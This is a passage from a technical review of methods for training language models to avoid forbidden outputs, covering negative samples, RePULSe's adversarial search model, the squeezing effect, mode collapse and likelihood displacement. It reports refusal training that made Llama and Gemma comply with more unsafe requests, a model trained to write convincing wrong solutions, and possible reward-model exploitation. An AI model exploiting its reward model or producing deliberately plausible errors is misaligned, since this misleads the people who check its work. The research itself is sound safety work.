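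The first two tests of the method used points in two dimensions. In the first, the data formed several clusters, each with a forbidden region at its centre. In the second, the data were spread evenly around many forbidden circles.

| Permitted examples | Forbidden examples | Violations, first test | Violations, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 16,000 | 0 | 11.9% | 3.3% |
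| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In the first test, training on 1,000 permitted and 1,000 negative examples led to a sixth as many violations as training on 16,000 permitted examples. In the second test, the same mixture also beat the 16,000 permitted examples, but by much less. These tests suit negative data well because 1,000 points can cover the forbidden parts of a small flat area quite densely. No realistic number of examples could cover the forbidden parts of the space of all programs or conversations as densely.

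The benefits were smaller on 12 engineering tasks, where designs had to meet physical limits or industry standards. The three-class method significantly reduced violations on eight of them. The violation rate fell from 0.33% to 0.07% for gearboxes and from 4.8% to 3.8% for car bodies in impact tests. For ship hulls, which had to satisfy many rules at once, it fell only from 94% to 92%. An older method, which puts forbidden and generated designs in the same class, often produced fewer violations but matched the real designs less well.

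A further experiment compared two sources of negatives. The models generated images of load-bearing structures, in which all the material had to be connected. One set consisted mostly of valid structures to which a program had added small floating patches. The other contained disconnected structures that an ordinary GAN had generated.

| Negatives | Violations, older method | Violations, three-class method |
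|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GAN) | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Floating patches added by a program | 28.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistakes made by a GAN | 15.5% | 14.8% |

The older method was not significantly better with the artificial negatives than with no negatives, but it did almost as well as the newer method when the negatives were a GAN's real mistakes. The three-class method produced fewer disconnected structures with the artificial negatives, but the average share of the image taken up by disconnected material rose from 0.20% to 0.28%. That share fell to 0.11% with real mistakes as negatives. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the real mistakes are more informative because they lie closer to permitted designs.

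### Plausible and obvious mistakes

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for mathematical reasoning in language models. Preference training often uses any solution with a wrong final answer as the rejected one, and many of these solutions contain obvious flaws. A model may learn to avoid those without getting better at spotting subtle ones.

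To get more convincing mistakes, they trained a separate model with a reversed reward. The model earned the most for a well-formatted solution with a wrong answer, plus a bonus if a reward model and a language model acting as judge rated the reasoning highly. Correct answers earned only a small bonus, and badly formatted ones received a penalty. The reward model scored most of its solutions close to correct ones, and most ordinary wrong solutions far lower. The convincing solutions tended to apply a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, while the most common problem in ordinary wrong solutions was faulty logic.

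They then took models that had already had reinforcement learning and trained them further with DPO, using each model's own correct solutions as the preferred outputs. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
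| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary mistakes made all three models worse, and plausible ones clearly worked better. But plausible mistakes improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could be partly chance. The abstract reports a larger improvement of 2.03%, but this matches the gap to a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to imitate wrong solutions.

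Incorrectly labelled negatives did much more damage. In a separate experiment on the original Qwen2.5-7B, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the rejected solutions to be wrong. The average on the five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.5 to 27.0, below the 33.3 that the model scored before this training. An unreliable checker could cause the same problem for a hard constraint, because every permitted output that it wrongly flags becomes a negative sample.

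### Why successful training runs out of violations

On-policy training targets the model's current mistakes, but it finds fewer of them as it succeeds. In the running example, a batch of 500 samples contains about 50 violations when token A has probability 0.10. Once training has cut that probability to 0.00075, most batches contain none. At a probability of one in a million, a violation appears about once in 2,000 batches. With a policy gradient, violations that are never sampled can become less likely only indirectly, when permitted outputs gain probability or when the model generalises from similar cases.

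Increasing the penalty gives each sampled violation more weight in training, but doesn't make violations appear more often in the samples. Some risk-sensitive methods train only on the worst-scoring samples, but if these come from the model itself, the methods have to generate and discard many others. Even very rare violations add up over many requests, so a developer may want to keep training long after violations become hard to find.

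### A second model that looks for violations

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues propose RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find these rare outputs. RePULSe searches for bad outputs to a given prompt, whereas most automated attacks on language models search for prompts that cause bad outputs.

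The second model's target is a distorted version of the main model p. For an output x with reward r(x), it is

σ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−κ r(x))

where κ is a positive number. This is the formula for the best distribution under a KL-penalised reward, but with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours outputs that have a low reward and that the main model is still relatively likely to produce. Suppose that the reward is −1 for A and 0 for the other tokens, and that κ is 10. The formula then multiplies the odds of A by about 22,000, so when the main model gives A a probability of 0.00075, the target gives it 94%.

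Each training step has four parts:

1. The second model q, which can start as a copy of the main one, generates several outputs for a prompt.
2. Each output gets the weight p(x) exp(−κ r(x)) / q(x), and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. An update also moves q closer to σ.
3. The main model generates its own outputs, and REINFORCE trains it on their rewards as usual.
4. An added negative-likelihood loss lowers the main model's probability of the outputs from the first step, in proportion to their weights.

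The weights correct for differences between q and its target. In the example, if q produces A and B equally often, A gets 96% of the total weight and the harmless B gets 4%. When the added loss is set to a tenth of full strength, the downward push on A is more than 100 times as strong as the average push from the reward alone.

Zhao and colleagues train q with the target first in the KL divergence, because this penalises q for missing any kind of bad output. They chose negative likelihood over unlikelihood because unlikelihood weakens as a token becomes rare, but did not test this choice.

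### Testing RePULSe

The first test was small enough for the researchers to calculate the violation probability exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier provided the reward. The researchers counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a short list of mostly swear words. They added the probability that the first token was bad to the probability that a harmless first token was followed by a bad second one. Covering every possible harmless first token took about 50,000 evaluations of the model.

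Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of a bad output but then made little progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward. However, the trained model's typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong KL penalty, the completions became varied and sensible again, and RePULSe still had the better tradeoff between average reward and the probability of a bad output.

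The other tests used two more realistic settings, with 20,000 training prompts that mixed ordinary and harmful requests:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Counted as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models, so each step takes about twice as much computation. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved lower rates of bad outputs for a given average return (the reward minus the KL penalty), though in the first setting this advantage appeared only at the lower rates of bad outputs. The advantage was larger when every method made the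 same number of updates.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a prompt, but this test covered only ten prompts. In both settings, the reward model used in training was also used to identify bad outputs, so the results don't show whether the models learned to exploit its errors.

Zhao and colleagues think half the updates were enough because the models were close to the point where further training stops helping. With weaker KL penalties, which make training take longer, RePULSe could beat the other methods after the same number of passes through the data, but it fell far behind when the other methods had twice as many passes.

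Larger models may also be harder for the second model to search. The second model has to keep finding new kinds of bad output as the main model changes, and it has little to learn from if the main model rarely produces any. A successful search is also risky because the second model learns to produce harmful outputs. The researchers warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone leaked or stole it.

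## What penalties do to diversity

Without a strong KL penalty, RePULSe produced repetitive completions, which shows that training can remove many harmless outputs along with the forbidden ones. This may be partly because of how a softmax redistributes probability after a penalty.

### Where the removed probability goes

A negative-likelihood step raises the logit of every permitted token in proportion to that token's probability. In the running example, a step of size 1 has this result:

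| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.027 | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.035 |
| Filtered distribution | 0 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 |

C and D are permitted and their logits went up, but they still lost probability because B's logit went up by more. B's probability rose by 0.125, and only 0.073 of that came from A.

The result is different when the forbidden token is dominant. Suppose at another point in the text a forbidden token P has probability 0.70, and permitted tokens Q and R have 0.20 and 0.10. One step of the same size changes these to 0.594, 0.280 and 0.127, so both permitted tokens become more likely.

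A simple rule covers both cases. For a small step, a permitted token gains if its probability is higher than

Σ_j p(j)² − p(forbidden token)

where the sum runs over all tokens. In the first case this threshold is 0.435 − 0.10 = 0.335, and only B is above it. In the second it is 0.54 − 0.70, which is negative, so every permitted token gains. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest single probability. Penalising the most likely token therefore raises all the others, at least to begin with.

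The benefit doesn't last if the penalty continues:

| Steps | P (forbidden) | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.237 | 0.586 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.950 | 0.047 |

Once Q has replaced P as the dominant token, R's probability starts to fall, and after six steps it is less than half its starting value.

Penalties are most wasteful when the token is already rare. In a model that has nearly reached the filtered distribution, with A at 0.00075 and the other three tokens in their original proportions, another full negative-likelihood step lowers A by about 0.0006. It also lowers C by 0.065 and D by 0.021, and moves all of this probability to B.

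The unlikelihood loss would barely move the model at that point. But unlikelihood, negative likelihood and the average policy-gradient penalty all push these logits in the same direction, so if training adjusts the logits directly in small steps, they move the model along the same path at different speeds. For the running example, the path is:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
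| 0.01 | 0.811 | 0.155 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 0.925 | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

On this path, a model with a violation rate of one in a million has practically one output. Unlikelihood preserves more variety only because training with it tends to stop nearer the top of the table. Training needs something that raises the probability of C and D again to leave this path, such as a KL penalty, a filtered target or good text that contains them.

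### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that a penalty lowers the probability of the penalised label and raises that of the most likely other label. They also describe trends that they don't prove. Likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the penalised label is already rare. The threshold above helps explain the last two trends, since a peaked distribution has a large sum of squares and a rare label subtracts little from it.

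Ren and Sutherland mainly apply their analysis to DPO on a fixed dataset. People or other models usually wrote the replies in such a dataset, so the model being trained may assign the rejected ones very low probability. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of replies similar to the preferred and rejected ones, and all of them became less likely during DPO. The preferred replies rarely became less likely during ordinary likelihood fine-tuning. They argue that the lost probability went to outputs that were already likely, which might explain why some models start repeating phrases. The replies' probability also fell further when the model had gone through more fine-tuning before DPO.

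In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run on Pythia-410M, preferred, rejected and unrelated replies all became much less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. They also reproduced the effect in a simple classifier without a language model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect in models that process images and text to rejected answers that are "easy negatives". The loss on a pair containing an easy negative is already small, but the push against the rejected answer can still be disproportionately large.

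DPO's upward push on the preferred reply directly offsets the penalty on the rejected reply only while the two replies share the same context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect can become more complicated in real models, where parameters are shared and the upward and downward pushes act at once.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when the penalty begins. In Mouiche and Bahi's test this did not help preferred replies, which fell by 12.20 instead of 11.90, but unrelated replies fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55. The remedy is also awkward for a hard constraint, because it first trains the model to produce the forbidden outputs.

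Mouiche and Bahi's own gate, which fades the penalty on a rejected reply once it is rare, did much better. They also combined it with DPO-Shift, a loss that weakens the rejected term for all pairs on a common schedule. DPO-Shift alone still lowered preferred replies by 10.60 and unrelated ones by 25.07. With the gate added, preferred replies rose by at least 1.23 and unrelated ones fell by no more than 3.37. Weakening the penalties on rare replies therefore helped far more than weakening every penalty, which is new evidence for the squeezing explanation. However, these figures measure the probabilities of fixed replies, not the variety of what the model writes.

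### Training on penalties alone

Research on mathematical reasoning provides evidence on the other side. It usually measures variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Estimating this from only k attempts per problem is noisy, so researchers generate a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

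where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer in four attempts, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

If wrong answers count as violations, pass@1 is one minus the violation rate. Pass@k for large k measures whether the model has kept some probability on a correct answer to each problem. A correct answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. A model can therefore have a high pass@256 and still produce frequent violations. Pass@256 also doesn't measure how many different correct answers the model can give.

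*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that learned only from its correct answers, with a reward of +1, to one that learned only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. Each model generated eight answers to each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three test sets.

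| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
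| Penalties, and rewards at a tenth of full strength | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model trained only on penalties, with no reward for correct answers, had single-attempt accuracy close to that of the full algorithms. Its entropy on test problems stayed near that of the untrained model throughout training, while the entropy of the model trained only on rewards dropped quickly. PPO and GRPO fell in between.

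Zhu and colleagues write that training with penalties alone improved pass@k at every k up to 256. But at k = 256, the penalty-only model only matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, and it led on AIME 2025 by two problems out of 30. The evidence that training only on rewards does harm is stronger, since it lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points. The penalty-only model was also more accurate than the reward-only model on MATH, so its answers did not stay varied merely because it learned less.

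Results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, were similar. This model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, nearly the 94.5% it scores with long reasoning. Rewards alone did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

### How far the arithmetic explains both findings

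Zhu and colleagues' explanation sounds like the squeezing effect in reverse. A penalty raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probability, which they count as an advantage because it preserves the model's estimates of which alternatives are plausible. The two calculations above show how both descriptions can be right. A penalty raises all the alternatives when the model is confidently wrong, but mostly raises the most likely token when the penalised token is rare.

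On-policy sampling makes the first case more common. A model draws likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, so most penalties fall on tokens with substantial probability, while a fixed dataset can contain rejected tokens that the model would almost never choose. On-policy penalties also stop once the model stops making errors. Suppose the model in the example with P, Q and R draws one token at a time and takes a full step against P each time it draws P. The six steps in the table then take 80 draws on average, including 58 for the last step, which a fixed dataset would apply immediately.

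Wrong solutions contain plenty of punctuation and correct grammar. A policy-gradient penalty, unlike the unlikelihood loss, barely lowers the probability of these tokens when the model is almost certain of them.

On-policy sampling may delay the concentration without preventing it. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when training on penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. Training on the correct answers as well, at a tenth of full strength, avoided the decline. The decline resembles the later rows of the table for P, Q and R, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether squeezing caused it, and damage to shared parameters could have a similar effect.

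Penalising wrong answers and rewarding correct ones give the same average gradient, so the calculations can't explain the gap between them in the experiments. That gap must come from individual samples and how the optimiser handles them.

Training on rewards may reduce diversity by reinforcing whichever correct answer the model happens to draw first. Suppose a problem has two equally good answers and the model gives each with probability 0.5. With rewards only, a step of size 1 on the first answer drawn raises its probability to 0.73, so the model is more likely to draw that answer again and reinforce it further. With penalties only, the probabilities don't change, because neither answer is wrong. GRPO also makes no reward update when all the answers in a group are correct, which could be why the model trained with it lost less entropy than the one trained only on rewards.

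Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen models, which can already solve many mathematical problems before this kind of training. They suggest that penalties work well because these models have good alternatives to the penalized answer. Penalties would help less with a model whose second choice is usually wrong too.

### Protecting alternatives during reinforcement learning

Some researchers argue that squeezing also occurs in on-policy training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which rewarding one correct path makes the others rarer, and penalties then fail to restore them. Rewards can't restore them either once the model stops sampling them.

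The APO method changes only the updates on wrong answers. At each token of a wrong answer, it takes the eight tokens most likely under the reference model, excluding the penalised one. The update then lowers the penalised token's probability and, with a weight of 0.1, raises the total probability of these "anchors". Eight seemed enough because, on 1,000 MATH problems, the next token of a correct solution was among the reference model's top eight 97% of the time, but was its top choice only 84% of the time.

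APO was tested on five sets of mathematical problems. The table shows average scores, with 256 attempts per problem on the three smaller sets and 16 on the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, many attempts | Llama-3.2-3B, one attempt | Llama-3.2-3B, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 77.0 | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 76.6 | 25.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.5 | 75.1 | 22.0 | 47.0 |
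| Penalties only | 48.6 | 77.4 | – | – |
| APO | 50.7 | 78.1 | 25.5 | 47.1 |

The row for penalties only is a separate test of Zhu and colleagues' method, and it agrees with their results. Accuracy matched GRPO's, and coverage over many attempts was slightly higher. But GRPO barely reduced this Qwen model's diversity. The large loss was in Llama, where GRPO lowered coverage over many attempts by 11 points and APO recovered only about three. Wang and colleagues did not try penalties alone on Llama, which would have been the more informative test.

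The anchors raised average single-attempt accuracy on the Qwen model only slightly, from 48.9% to 50.7%. The gain is probably small because APO raises each anchor in proportion to its current probability, just as the penalty does. In the running example, all three permitted tokens would be anchors, and the pull towards them would have the same direction as the push away from A. APO can keep probability from moving to tokens outside the anchor set, but it doesn't stop B's probability from growing while C's shrinks.

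Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, take the opposite approach and add a second kind of training. After a period of GRPO, the model trains to imitate a selection of the answers it has just generated, with preference for those it considered unlikely. The two phases then alternate. I​n the table, each figure is an average over five competition problem sets and three sizes of training set:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@128 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@128 |
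|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 40.0 | 2.4 | 34.7 |
| GRPO | 3.0 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 48.7 |
| SPS | 3.3 | 44.2 | 7.3 | 50.0 |

Huo and colleagues' conclusion that SPS consistently beats the other methods on pass@128 is roughly true for the smaller model but not for the larger one. On the larger model, SPS did better than GRPO in six of the 15 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in three, and its single-attempt accuracy was lower. GRPO by itself raised the larger model's pass@128 by 14 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. It is also unclear how the imitation phase produced its effect, because its learning rate was a thousandth of GRPO's.

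SPS has a more basic problem as a way to enforce a hard constraint. The unlikely answers it selects are mainly wrong, with correct ones added when there are too few wrong ones. In mathematics, putting a little more probability on wrong solutions may be acceptable for the sake of exploration. But if the wrong answers are forbidden outputs, this phase trains the model to violate the constraint.

### Collapse from the reward objective itself

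Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises. Two other groups write about mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs although others are about as good. Both argue that the objective causes it and that better exploration would not fix it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that picks one outcome from a list and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. Let a(i) be the reward of outcome i minus the current average. They prove that the ratio of any two probabilities changes at the rate

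d/dt log( p(i) / p(j) ) = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability, so a more probable outcome grows faster than a less probable one with the same reward. In the running example, with a reward of 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for A, the log-odds of B against C increase at a rate of (0.60 − 0.25) × 0.10, or 0.035.

The last factor in that product is the violation rate, so the drift slows as violations become rarer. In this idealised setting it never quite stops, and late in training the ratio of B to C grows roughly with the square root of training time. The model follows the same path as in the earlier table, with B going from 0.60 to 0.997. If every outcome has the same reward, every a(i) is zero and the equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts no change, although they say that collapse occurs even when rewards are equal. Their argument for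 equally good outputs requires either a worse output that the model still samples or the random drift described above.

The drift also requires an objective that contains only reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) add a KL penalty in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and study the optimal distribution, regardless of how training reaches it. For a reverse KL penalty, this distribution is the reference model's p(x) times exp(r(x)/β), rescaled to sum to one, where r(x) is the reward and β is the penalty's strength. Permitted outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, so a KL penalty of any strength removes the drift at the optimum, though a weak one may correct it very slowly.

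GX-Chen and colleagues want all good outputs to be likely, so they still count this as collapse when the reference model strongly favours one of the outputs. Under a hard constraint with no other reward, the goal is to keep the original ratios. Their first kind of collapse is therefore a fault only if the developer wants to broaden the original model rather than preserve it.

Training can reduce diversity among permitted outputs when they earn different rewards. If two outputs start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy makes it e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. That factor is about 10⁴³ when β is 0.001, a commonly used value, but only 2.7 when β is 0.1. A penalty for violations doesn't cause this problem by itself, but developers often combine one with a graded score for helpfulness or style, and with a small β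 the model then produces little besides the top-scoring outputs.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every output the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. This is correct, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

The formula also qualifies the usual claim that reverse KL favours a few outputs while forward KL covers many. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this claim holds mainly for models too simple to match the target. A model flexible enough to match the target does so at the optimum of either divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues found large differences between divergences in their Lean experiments, but the two results are compatible because training in those experiments stopped well short of the target.

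Each group proposes to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give every good output a bonus that cancels its disadvantage under the reference model. The bonus for output y is β · log( p(z) / p(y) ), where z is the good output in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. In the running example with β at 0.2, C would earn 1.175 and D 1.497, compared with 1 for B. At the optimum, B, C and D would each have a probability of one third, and A would have about 0.0004. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and models that design molecules.

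Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give answer B, three give C and one gives D, the rewards become 1.33, 5.33 and 16. A cap on the scaling, which in their best setting limits it to a factor of five, keeps the rare answers from dominating. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known list of valid answers, and measured how many of them each trained model could find:

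| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO had removed. The first result also depended heavily on the settings. With 32 samples per group instead of 16 and the same cap, the figure was 25.6%. The method also needs outcomes that recur. If all 16 samples are different pieces of prose, each has a frequency of one in 16 and the method scales them all equally, unless a program can group them by something like their final answer.

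Both changes are meant to give equally good outputs roughly equal probability, which suits a search for molecules or hypotheses. If the constraint is a banned word in ordinary prose, the same target would make the model's least likely permitted tokens as probable as its best ones, even those whose only merit is that they satisfy the rule.

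## Permitted outputs that share patterns with forbidden ones

Penalizing forbidden outputs can reduce the variety of everything a model writes. The risk is greater for permitted outputs that resemble a forbidden one, because the model produces both from the same tokens or similar internal representations.

### A shared beginning

Paech and colleagues use the word "catatonic" to illustrate a problem with token banning. If the model's vocabulary splits the word into "cat" and "atonic", banning the token "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with "cat". Training the model to avoid "catatonic" can also suppress those other words, but more gradually.

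At some point in a text, let "cat" have probability 0.2, and let "atonic" have probability 0.1 after "cat". The forbidden word then has probability 0.02, and the permitted words that start with "cat" share the other 0.18. Training could halve the forbidden word's probability by changing either token:

| Change | "Catatonic" | Permitted words starting with "cat" | Reverse KL from the original (nats) |
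|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Halve p(cat) | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.037 |
| Halve p(atonic given cat) | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.003 |
| Filtered distribution | 0 | 0.184 | 0.020 |

The first change halves the probability of every permitted word that starts with "cat", while the second does not lower their probability. But a penalty on the whole word depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so both changes reduce the loss by the same amount.

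In practice, gradient descent makes both changes at once. Negative likelihood pushes the logit of "cat" down by 0.8 and the logit of "atonic" down by 0.9. If training lowers the two logits equally until the forbidden word has half its original probability, the permitted words lose about a quarter of theirs.

A KL penalty distinguishes between the two changes, since it is 11 times as large for halving p(cat) as for the other change. A developer can also penalise "atonic" alone, much as SafeCoder masks the tokens that a security fix left unchanged. Final token preference optimization penalises "cat", but only in contexts where the model went on to write the banned word.

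### Similarity inside the network

Two outputs can affect each other even if they have no tokens in common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred outputs during preference training. Earlier researchers had attributed this to long replies, large datasets or limited model capacity, so the team tested the simplest case it could, a single prompt with one-token answers.

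Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After brief likelihood training on the preferred answers, the researchers trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
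|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could thus make it answer "Yes". This couldn't happen if training adjusted the logits directly, because a DPO step on two single tokens would always raise the preferred token's probability, so the explanation must involve how the network computes its logits.

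A language model represents the text so far as a vector h, its hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product of h and W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction of W_preferred − W_rejected, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction.

In this invented example, each unembedding has two numbers. The first could represent negation and the second emphasis. The hidden embedding starts at (1, −2), and training moves it by (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1).

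| | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Change in logit | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Probability before | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Probability after | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The step lowers the loss because it puts "No" much further ahead of "Never". But "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so moving away from it also moves the model away from negation, and "Yes" gains the most probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability tends to fall further when its unembedding has a larger inner product with the rejected token's.

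### A score for similar pairs

For replies of several tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too. Let H+ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred reply, and H− the same sum for the rejected reply. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

CHES = H+ · H− − ‖H+‖²

For example, if H+ is (3, 1), a rejected reply with H− = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, and one with H− = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. The theory predicts more displacement for the first pair. However, the theory treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable parameters, which ignores how a real network produces them, and the score sets varying coefficients to 1.

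Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other nor the inner product of their final hidden embeddings predicted the result.

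The score also tends to be higher when the rejected reply is longer, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models. Correcting the score for length avoids favouring pairs with short rejected replies.

Larger datasets create more opportunities for interference between pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. This made the preferred reply and another reply similar in meaning more likely, and the rejected reply less likely. After one step on many pairs together, many of the preferred replies had become less likely, which the researchers attribute partly to similarities in meaning between replies. Displacement also occurs with a single pair, so interference between pairs can be only part of the cause.

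These results seem to conflict with the advice to pair a forbidden output with a nearly identical permitted one. Masking resolves part of the conflict by keeping the penalty off the tokens that the two outputs share, but it can't help at the token where they differ. If the model represents a weak key size and a strong one similarly, penalizing the weak one can still make the strong one less likely, so a likelihood loss on the correct token remains useful.

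### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Displacement can increase violations of the rule that training is meant to enforce. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two replies, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both replies had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

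After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. If the rule is that the model must refuse every unsafe request, Llama's violation rate rose from 25.6% to 66.6%. The training had no term for helpfulness, so a competing objective doesn't explain this.

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair penalises one refusal in favour of another, like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it shifted probability to replies that complied. Pairs of two unsafe replies also caused displacement. Refusal rates fell whether the model was trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of unsafe replies.

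They compared three remedies:
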